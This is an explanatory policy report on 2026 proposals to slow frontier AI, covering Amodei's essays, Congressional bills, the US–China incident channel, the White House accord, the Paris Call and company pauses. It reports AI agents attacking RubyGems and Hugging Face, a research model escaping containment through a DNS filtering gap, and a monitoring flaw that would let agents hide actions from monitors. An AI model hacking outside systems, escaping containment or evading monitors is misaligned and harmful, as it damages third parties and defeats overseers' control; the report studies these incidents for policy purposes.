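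The delay could be much longer if China slowed down as well. If export controls on chips held Chinese developers to three-quarters of their normal pace while American companies went at half speed, the 8-month lead would last 32 months and the delay would be 16 months. This is presumably why Amodei wants Washington to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei now backs three bills for this purpose, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. The calculation also assumes that Chinese developers learn nothing from American ones. If they partly follow American work, a slowdown in the United States would slow them too.

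Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't just stop developing AI, but complains that Amodei never defines the lead he wants to protect. A country can be ahead in model benchmarks and behind in robots, factories or energy. Amodei says a lead would let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard replies that somebody still has to mine the minerals and build the drones. He also thinks a large American lead might push Beijing to act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the lead became permanent.

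The definitions matter for the plan because L in the equation above could be 4 months on one measure and much longer on another. American companies also have more than ten times as many data centres as China, by the estimates Bauschard cites, so they might recover quickly after losing a narrow lead. Bauschard is less fair when he says that Amodei treats China's AI as an obedient tool of the state. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei's first worry is that Chinese projects would run alignment risks.

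### Three endorsements in nine hours

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, timed the responses for Axios. Amodei published at 10 a.m. in Washington.

- At about 11 a.m. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." He didn't commit to anything. His AI company, xAI, is now part of SpaceX.
- At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". He also said that OpenAI would bring in independent evaluators with access like Anthropic's.
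- At 7 p.m. Hassabis, who now chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said that "the details need working through". He didn't promise evaluators or a slower pace.

Altman was the only one of the three to promise something an outsider could later check. In an interview released the same day, he also told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. If safety was the reason, OpenAI is making a real sacrifice, though a company can have several reasons to put off a share sale. Berkowitz's account does not list Meta, another frontier developer, among the endorsers.

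Berkowitz writes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, which overlooks his signature on the 2023 pause letter.

Like the July petition, the endorsements may have reduced mistrust between the companies a little. But a developer that planned to keep racing would also have endorsed the plan, because it would want its rivals to slow down. Berkowitz himself wanted to see whether the companies would agree on what "slow" meant and then follow through.

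### Sacks, Trump and the objection that the plan was empty

That night David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to start slowing down before any law required it. In a post that Berkowitz quotes, Sacks wrote that if they didn't, it would show that the plan was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or a stunt for the congressional elections, which were 51 days away.

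Sacks had a point. Companies don't need a law to give evaluators access, delay a training run or keep a new model out of their own research, and any of these would have been better evidence of sincerity than a post on X. Anthropic did delay a training run later that autumn. But a company that sincerely wants a joint slowdown would also fail his test if it expected to be overtaken when slowing alone. That Saturday, Sacks also warned that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. If he believes that, he was daring the companies to do something he thinks would harm the country.

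In many Truth Social posts that week, President Trump treated AI as a contest to be won. Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. But the administration has not rejected the whole plan. Amodei later credited the White House with a hotline to China for reporting incidents and an accord calling for steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

Others complained that the plan lacked detail. Critics summarised by 新浪网 pointed out that Amodei had given no dates, no definition of "slow" and no method of verification. Some objected that if companies choose their own evaluators, the evaluations could be just for show. Two months later, Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that pacing was a popular idea, but "no one knows what that means" or how to implement it. He thinks governments will probably try to slow AI at some point,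 and that they will pick a flawed method if nobody has worked out a good one by then.

### Part 2 and its five principles

Amodei answered some of this on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an outline for American legislation on frontier AI. He wants any law to contain at least five elements:

1. Risk assessments. A developer would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents in public.
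2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would carry out mandatory tests.
3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier developer would have to admit them, as Anthropic has.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend it substantially.
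5. Pacing. Here Amodei favours blocking the training or use of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

He also wants the government to be able to block a model's commercial release, or a company's internal training and use of it, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. The government would have to follow a defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. This goes much further than his September proposal because it adds the penalty Karpf found missing. A company that can't legally train or sell its model loses most of what it hoped to gain from cutting corners.

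The duty to disclose incidents would also be useful in cases like the one in May, when OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a repository of free software, and flooded it with around 2,000 malicious packages. The public learned of this only in September, from independent researchers. 新浪网 notes that in almost any other regulated industry, the company would have had to report such an event by a deadline.

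The waiting period is the most original part of the plan. Researchers would keep using the previous model during the wait, so work would slow down but not stop. To check compliance, someone would need to know which model a company's staff used for each job. An evaluator embedded in the company could find this out, but satellites and power meters can't show it.

In his reaction for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days on every improvement from January 2027 would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months. It would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. The delays are small because the older models keep contributing during the wait.

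Anthropic has adopted a trial version in which each wait lasts only 14 days. Häggström, who thinks developers need to stop altogether, writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that this is so inadequate it nearly leaves him speechless. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from dangerous capabilities. Six waits would then add 84 days, but only if all research stopped during each one. Lifland is less critical. He expects the 14-day version to delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks if Anthropic keeps it up, and he likes that a company is practising the technique.

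### Why Amodei rejects a pause but says he would stop

In the same essay, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. He added that Anthropic "would stop" if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was not possible.

This doesn't strictly contradict Anthropic's June call for an option to pause, since a company can want the option without wanting to use it. The September essay fits this reading, because in it Amodei ranked a joint pause as the most ambitious of four possible agreements and dismissed it only for the short term. By November he had dropped that qualification, which makes the two positions harder to reconcile.

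The promise to stop is even harder to interpret. Anthropic withdrew its old pledge to pause because it thought that stopping alone would let less careful developers take the lead. Yet here Amodei says the company would stop if it decided that nobody could build AI safely. He doesn't describe what evidence would persuade Anthropic of that, and nobody outside the company could hold it to the promise.

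Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe that competent management and moderate caution can make the risks very small, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier while setting an example. In his view, Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. The value of a slowdown seems to depend on whether this belief is correct. A slowdown gives companies time for careful engineering, but if careful engineering isn't enough, they will build the dangerous system anyway when the time runs out.

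### Three proposals in Congress

By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced models, and all three would let the government block a dangerous one. They differ in what a developer has to do before it comes to that:

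- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

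The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's outline because it includes both the evaluators and a form of speed limit. It would also address the worry about companies choosing their own evaluators. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, after the period from about March to September 2027 in which Amodei fears a swarm of agents could take over the internet.

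Even a model that is never released can speed up its developer's research, or escape from a test as OpenAI's agents did. Schiff's approval requirement applies before release, so by itself it would come too late to prevent this. The power Amodei requested over internal training and use therefore matters more for pacing than a licence to sell.

A more drastic bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban artificial superintelligence. It would shut down offending companies and imprison people for up to 20 years. Amodei rejected it in his CBS interview because a complete ban would give up the medical breakthroughs he expects from AI.

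### Should a deal with China come first?

Lifland supports much of Part 2, including the risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators and the government's power to block models. He mainly objects that a slowdown in the United States alone would be far too short. He thinks it will take many years, not one or two, to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. America's lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks only an international agreement can make the risk very small. Amodei says little about international coordination in Part 2, and Lifland reads him as implying that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough.

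He would therefore have the United States pause AI research and development first, as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it was serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government looked for other ways to slow China down.

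With the worked example's lead of 8 months, a complete American pause of 6 months would leave a lead of 2 months if China carried on. If the American government then failed to get a deal, it would have very little time left for the careful pace that Amodei wants. China might also draw out the talks, since every month of talking would narrow the American lead.

But Amodei's order of steps has a similar weakness. A domestic slowdown would also use up the US lead, only more slowly, and the United States would then face the same negotiation with less to offer. An early pause would at least show commitment by giving something up, which the September endorsements did not. Amodei does say the steps needn't happen strictly in order, so his plan allows talks with China to begin now.

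Which of them is right depends mostly on how long alignment will take, and neither can show that his estimate is correct. If it takes a year or two, a domestic slowdown combined with effective chip controls might provide just enough time. If it takes five years, no American company or government can provide enough time alone. The longer timeline seems likely enough that negotiations shouldn't wait for a domestic law, but it is less clear that the United States should stop all research before negotiations start.

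Lifland and Amodei also disagree about what to measure. Lifland would rather cap the computing power companies may use for AI research than decide model by model whether safeguards have kept up, because the science of risk assessment is so immature that such decisions will be judgment calls. He still wants the government to have the power to make those decisions, since he trusts it more than the companies to weigh the public's interest.

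### Is it regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. Critics accuse the leading AI companies of wanting expensive rules that newcomers can't afford. According to Sina (新浪网), the investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that the plan would strangle open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic's hands. Sacks called the plan a "DMV" for AI, after the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues.

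In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that his company is winning the race he wants to slow. Anthropic had two profitable quarters in a row and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Congress was under pressure to act before the elections, and Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first might have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Evaluators and waiting periods look much easier for the companies to accept than the Sanders–Casar bill.

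Still, several of Amodei's requests carry risks for Anthropic that a company seeking only protection from competitors would have avoided. Much of the industry has campaigned for a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter ones, but Amodei opposes such a law. Developers that complied with the new rules could still be sued for harm caused by their carelessness. Evaluators could publish embarrassing findings, and the government could stop Anthropic from using its best model internally.

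These rules could burden Anthropic less than they burden some of its rivals. If every frontier developer has to wait 90 days, they all lose time but stay in the same order, which benefits whichever company is ahead. Fixed costs could also be much harder for smaller companies to bear. If evaluators, audits and paperwork cost $50 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion and 10% for one with sales of $500 million. Investors don't seem to have been alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of Part 2, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

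So the charge is fairly weak as a claim about Amodei's motives but stronger as a warning about the effects. Rules that burden the big laboratories can still entrench them, even if everyone involved is honest. Congress could reduce that danger by exempting developers well below the frontier and by having a public agency choose and pay the evaluators. A company can propose both measures, but it can't create a regulator independent of itself.

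## Three agreements of autumn 2026 and what happens if they are broken

While members of Congress worked on their bills, governments and companies agreed on three texts about advanced AI, none of which requires anyone to slow down. In late September the United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, and a few days later six companies signed a safety accord with President Trump. In November ten companies signed a declaration in Paris with a small group of governments.

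### A channel between Washington and Beijing

China's president, Xi Jinping, made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says the two governments agreed during the visit to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November. They also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. No company was a party to either agreement.

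The channel could be important in a crisis. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory and breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether the US government had attacked them. Through the channel, Washington could tell them that the break-in was an accident, and perhaps how to stop the agent. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline for similar reasons in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The hospital scenario is plausible, since OpenAI's agents have already broken into several systems belonging to other people.

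The arrangement doesn't need much enforcement. In the deterrence condition p × F > G, the gain G from ignoring a warning channel is usually small, because each side wants the other to answer when it calls. G is larger for a government that wants to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. To rule that out, the other side would want to see the agent's logs and instructions. The developer most likely has them, so a company could provide evidence that its government lacks.

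A government also can't warn anyone about an incident it hasn't heard of. OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems in May, but the public didn't find out until September, and a hotline would be of little use after a delay like that. In October, a new White House task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The hotline depends on rules of this kind, although this one is an instruction rather than a federal law.

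The arrangement is a very modest step towards slowing AI. An incident channel is easier to agree on than even the ban on narrow dangerous uses that Amodei thought most achievable, because it doesn't restrict anything. Both countries could comply fully and still develop AI as fast as they can. The 1963 hotline came nine years before the first SALT agreement, so a channel can precede real limits, but it doesn't guarantee them.

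### What China has been willing to sign

China has signed some international texts on AI. In February 2025 it was among 58 signatories of a declaration calling for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, which neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). Jie Tang, the founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, signed the 2025 appeal Global Call for AI Red Lines, according to its *Individual Signatories* list. The company had also signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu AI.

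All of this happened before the American companies asked for a slowdown in 2026, so it can't be a reply to them. The Fudan University commentary did respond to Anthropic's June proposal and stressed the proposal's limitations, but a university doesn't speak for the Chinese government or Chinese developers.

Beijing has obvious reasons to be wary of Amodei's plan in particular. If both countries accepted the same speed limit, the United States would keep its lead, and the export controls on chips that Amodei wants to maintain would hold China back further. A Chinese official could take the risks of AI very seriously and still consider this a bad offer. A warning about rogue agents, by contrast, is useful to whichever country is behind.

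### The White House accord's four layers

On 29 September Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading, because the accord covers frontier models generally. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump ordered federal agencies that day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

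The accord fits on one page, plus a page of signatures. It calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
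2. An internal team that checks whether these controls are working and whether the company has fixed the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone above and ensures that the company acts on them.

Large companies organise their financial controls in much the same way, but those controls also rely heavily on the law. Accounting standards set out what an auditor should check, and since 2002 an American chief executive who knowingly certifies false accounts has risked prison. An AI auditor has much less guidance on what to check. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

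The fourth layer might be the most useful. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The story broke during Altman's speech at an OpenAI product event, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Under the accord, the internal team and the outside auditor could have taken such warnings directly to the board, bypassing the executives.

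But a board may also want to press ahead. Amodei wanted evaluators to have the right to publish their findings, which Mascellino doesn't mention, and the accord's auditors report to a committee of the company's directors. If an audit went badly, the public could therefore learn very little from it.

The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but that the signatories are committing to them regardless. Basu fairly calls this reference vague, since it doesn't specify which measures or when. Still, the reference makes it a little harder for a signatory to argue later that a law requiring the same four layers would be unreasonable.

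### Deadlines, but no penalty

The accord originally had no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that had asked for incident reports. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would lead the task force. It adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

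By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives these dates and lists SpaceX in place of xAI, which SpaceX absorbed.

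The dates are an improvement, because a reporter can ask each company in January whether it has an auditor and who it is. But a company can meet the deadline by signing a contract, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also appears free to write its own minimum standards, and the board meeting is only an aim. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators, so it presumably has less to do than the others.

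Semafor called the accord "nonbinding", according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution, and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that nobody announced a mechanism to enforce the accord.

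A company that broke the accord could still face legal action under other laws. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, which the plaintiffs say violated a California computer fraud law. If a company had promised to stop its models from hacking and then skipped the audit, plaintiffs would probably use that against it, because courts often treat accepted industry practice as evidence of what reasonable care requires. The FTC can also act against companies that deceive consumers, and has done so when firms broke their own privacy promises, but this power would be harder to apply to the accord. Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors, and Duball noticed that he left out the FTC.

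Companies may be more afraid of the administration itself. The US government buys AI, controls exports and opens investigations, so it can hurt a company without citing any clause of the accord. But a threat like this only deters a breach if keeping the promise makes the company safer. Let p be the chance that the government punishes a company that breaks the accord, and q the chance that it punishes a company that keeps the accord but has fallen out of favour for another reason. The deterrence condition then becomes

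(p − q) × F > G.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has a 30% chance of being punished if it breaks an agreement (p) and a 20% chance if it complies (q), and that the punishment would cost it $10 billion. Only the difference of 10 percentage points gives the company a reason to comply, so the threat deters breaches worth less than $1 billion. If q were zero, it would deter breaches worth up to $3 billion. Anthropic might have reason to worry about q, since Basu describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman" and the company might doubt that good behaviour would protect it. Written penalties and a fair procedure would help partly by reducing q.

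### The Paris Call

The third text came out of a meeting that France's president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted on 9 November. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that around 50 people took part, including Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists the first signatories: six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups, one of which was LawZero, founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

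The declaration stayed open to others. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omitted one company, Sakana AI. The companies on both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, as well as firms far from the frontier, such as Synthesia, which makes AI-generated videos. Hugging Face also signed, less than four months after OpenAI's agents broke into it.

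Its promises vary a lot in strength:

- Outside testing. Developers will disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and also "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already allows some outside testing could probably keep this promise by changing nothing.
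- Shutdown. Developers will build fail-safe mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.
- Publication. The signatories will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and create a shared public repository.
- Incidents. The signatories commit in general terms to information sharing and early warning. In detail, they only "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way, sharing timely information about serious ones, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.
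- Whistleblowers. Governments will offer confidential channels through which employees can raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

The shutdown promise is the companies' most concrete commitment. It covers models that a company never releases, which Schiff's proposed approval requirement would not. But it only requires developers to have an off switch and doesn't specify when they must use it.

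In the strongest-sounding sentence, the signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities establish or recognise. This largely repeats existing duties in France, where the EU's AI Act already applies, and requires nothing in a country that has no such standards.

The French safety group CeSIA said, with good reason, that the declaration lacks teeth. The text has no deadlines and no common limit on acceptable risk. It cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork, but those at least called on each company to set a risk threshold and stop if it couldn't stay below it. The French presidency's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the things that urgently need results. The word is missing from the same sentence in the Canadian version, but this makes little practical difference because the declaration never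 explains who would verify what.

A weak text can be worth having if it brings in countries that would refuse a strong one, but the Paris Call only partly did this. Britain and Japan are useful additions, and Britain already has a government institute that tests frontier models. The United States did not sign, though its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to Stanciuc.

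### Side by side

| | US–China arrangement | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 23–25 September | 29 September | 9 November |
| Who agreed | The two governments | Trump and six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Six governments and ten companies at first, nine of each on the list a day later |
| Promises | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | Four layers of control and auditing, and regular meetings on standards | Outside testing where appropriate, shutdown mechanisms, published results, and work on sharing incident reports |
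| Who checks | Nobody named | An internal team, a hired auditor and a board committee | Independent evaluators where appropriate, and national authorities where they have standards |
| Deadlines | Next round of talks in November | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None |
| Agreed consequence of a breach | None announced | None ("morally binding") | None |

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both corporate texts. Google and Meta signed only the promises to the US president, and Microsoft signed only those to Macron. Anthropic's offer to slow down depends on evidence about Chinese competitors, and neither text would provide much of it because no Chinese developer signed either one.

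The accord covers the leading American developers and is the only one of the three texts that includes both named companies and dates. If its auditors worked to a common standard and published their findings, it could become the first half of Amodei's plan. It is much further from the second half, which requires the companies to limit their pace.

### Did the companies bring this about?

Amodei published his plan on 12 September, and by the end of the month the United States had reached an understanding with China and signed an accord with the AI industry. The timing alone does not show that the companies brought about either agreement.

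This is least convincing for the US–China arrangement. Governments prepare state visits long in advance, and Xinhua's phrase "next round" suggests that the dialogue wasn't entirely new. An incident channel wasn't among the four agreements Amodei had listed, and both governments had reason enough to want one after watching AI agents break into computers all summer.

The companies' influence on the White House accord is easier to trace. By mid-September, leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that these talks began before that month's alarm and grew out of an essay Hassabis published in July. So the companies had been considering outside testing and common standards for some time before the accord included them.

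They had also considered tougher versions. Hassabis modelled his on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that most American stockbroking firms have to join and that can fine or expel them. The accord includes audits and meetings but no fines or expulsions. It also leaves out the slower pace that leaders at four of the six companies had endorsed 17 days earlier, which they either didn't press for at the White House or failed to get.

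Even the parts that match may have other causes. Mascellino connects the clause on hacking to incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. Duball attributes the pressure for action partly to those incidents and partly to the developers' calls for a slower pace. He also reports that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation, which would explain why the result was self-regulation. The companies probably shaped the accord's contents, but a president facing several hacking incidents a few weeks before an election might well have wanted some accord anyway.

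The Paris Call is the only one of the three that explicitly credits companies, stating that the efforts of policymakers, researchers and AI companies laid the groundwork for cooperation. The developers also took part in the discussions and had to accept the wording about themselves. They may have added "as appropriate", but only the negotiating drafts could show that. French diplomacy seems to have been at least as important as the companies. The declaration cites a UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September, and *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) presents the French foreign minister's account of what the article calls an unprecedented sequence at the Council.

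### What a voluntary text can still do

The most immediate benefit is publicity. Before the accord, a company without an outside auditor could say it had never promised one, but after 31 December it will have to explain to journalists, employees and investors why it has none. This pressure probably works better on Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete partly on their reputation for safety and need to keep researchers who care about it, than on a company whose customers and staff don't mind if it has no auditor.

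Voluntary agreements can also produce the standards a law would need. A legislature can't sensibly require an audit until somebody has worked out what auditors should look for. If the Paris signatories do publish their evaluations in one format, regulators could compare developers far more easily than they can from each company's own reports. The comparison would still depend on what each developer chose to treat as sensitive.

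The risk is that a voluntary accord takes the place of a law. Duball calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation. Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said of the accord that the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei and Zuckerberg called it a start. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only liability, regulation and a change in the race itself could reduce the risks.

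A company that signs a weak text may still ask for a stronger one. A month after signing in Paris, Microsoft called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) also calls for a discussion about whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off-limits. Such rules would bind Microsoft's rivals too, so calling for them is partly self-interested, but a company should also want them if it thinks voluntary promises aren't enough.

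In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised President Biden that they would test their models before release, partly with the help of independent experts. That October Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, but Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. More than three years after the companies' promise, the accord's third layer calls for four of them to hire outside assessors.

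State law may be a more durable route. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) penalises large frontier developers that don't follow their published safety frameworks. If a company wrote the accord's external audit or the Paris shutdown mechanism into its framework, California's attorney general could enforce what had been a voluntary promise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, says that how California uses the law could also affect the rest of the country and other governments.

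The act caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, but deterring the secret training run in the first worked example required a penalty of more than $12.5 billion, which is over 12,500 times as much.

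## Pauses and delays companies carried out in 2026

OpenAI had already stopped training its most capable models when Greg Brockman signed the White House accord for the company on 29 September. Neither the accord nor any federal law required it to stop. OpenAI halted part of its work twice in 2026, and Anthropic postponed a major training run. These cases give some evidence of what frontier developers do when they slow down on their own and how much time that gains.

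### OpenAI's two weeks in August

OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model on 7 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company said it slowed down because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and because it had early evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. OpenAI says Astra took no part in the July attack.

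The framework committed OpenAI to pausing a model's development at the Critical level while it worked out better safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. So the pause was partly OpenAI keeping a written promise, a few months after Anthropic had dropped a similar one.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer reinforces what works. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, with no start date. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, including some of Astra's.

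OpenAI wrote that its new security rules had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The only figure it gave was for monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored. With a fixed number of chips, a company would therefore complete about 17% less of this work (1 − 1 ÷ 1.2). Over a year, that is about two months of lost output, so the monitoring might slow OpenAI more than the pause did. But OpenAI can buy more chips, and the overhead applies to only some of its work.

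No outsider seems to have confirmed the pause, which OpenAI described in the past tense. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI that summer, but they were there to investigate the Hugging Face attack, mostly the week of 7 to 13 July (METR, 2026).

OpenAI announced on the same day that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that by early September OpenAI had begun releasing Astra, the first model it had rated Critical. The pause therefore lasted a few weeks. That isn't necessarily a failure, because the framework called for a pause to improve safeguards and OpenAI did improve them, although OpenAI alone decided when they were good enough.

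### The halt in September

The second stoppage was broader. It followed an incident on 20 September, when an internal research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, and used it to ask an external chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) relays OpenAI's account of the response. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand.

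In August, OpenAI said that its staff should pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes. A month later, it took far longer than that to switch off one training run after learning of a problem. An international pause would require every developer to stop many runs at once, so tested off switches are important. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

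OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and any use with tools for its most capable models, but not for less capable ones. It decided to resume only after validating its fixes and doing more adversarial testing. It also abandoned the run that had escaped, and planned a new one with better alignment training.

To test the fixes, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of the new environment. They found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses. Training resumed on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, but OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

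Outsiders could check some of OpenAI's defences, but not the halt itself. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but in October they said they hadn't verified this.

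### What Anthropic put off

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that make up a trained model and that a thief would try to copy. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would wait longer if necessary.

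The delay was one of four measures Anthropic took. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to safety work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

| Measure | What stops | What continues | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | The first stage of training the next model, until January or later | Smaller-scale research and sales of existing models | Evaluators inside the company |
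| Release hold | General release of new frontier models, until filters against misuse improve | Development and internal use | Anyone, because a general release is public |
| 14-day wait | Use of each new model that "advances the frontier" in research on making later models more capable | The same research with older models | Somebody who can see which models staff use |
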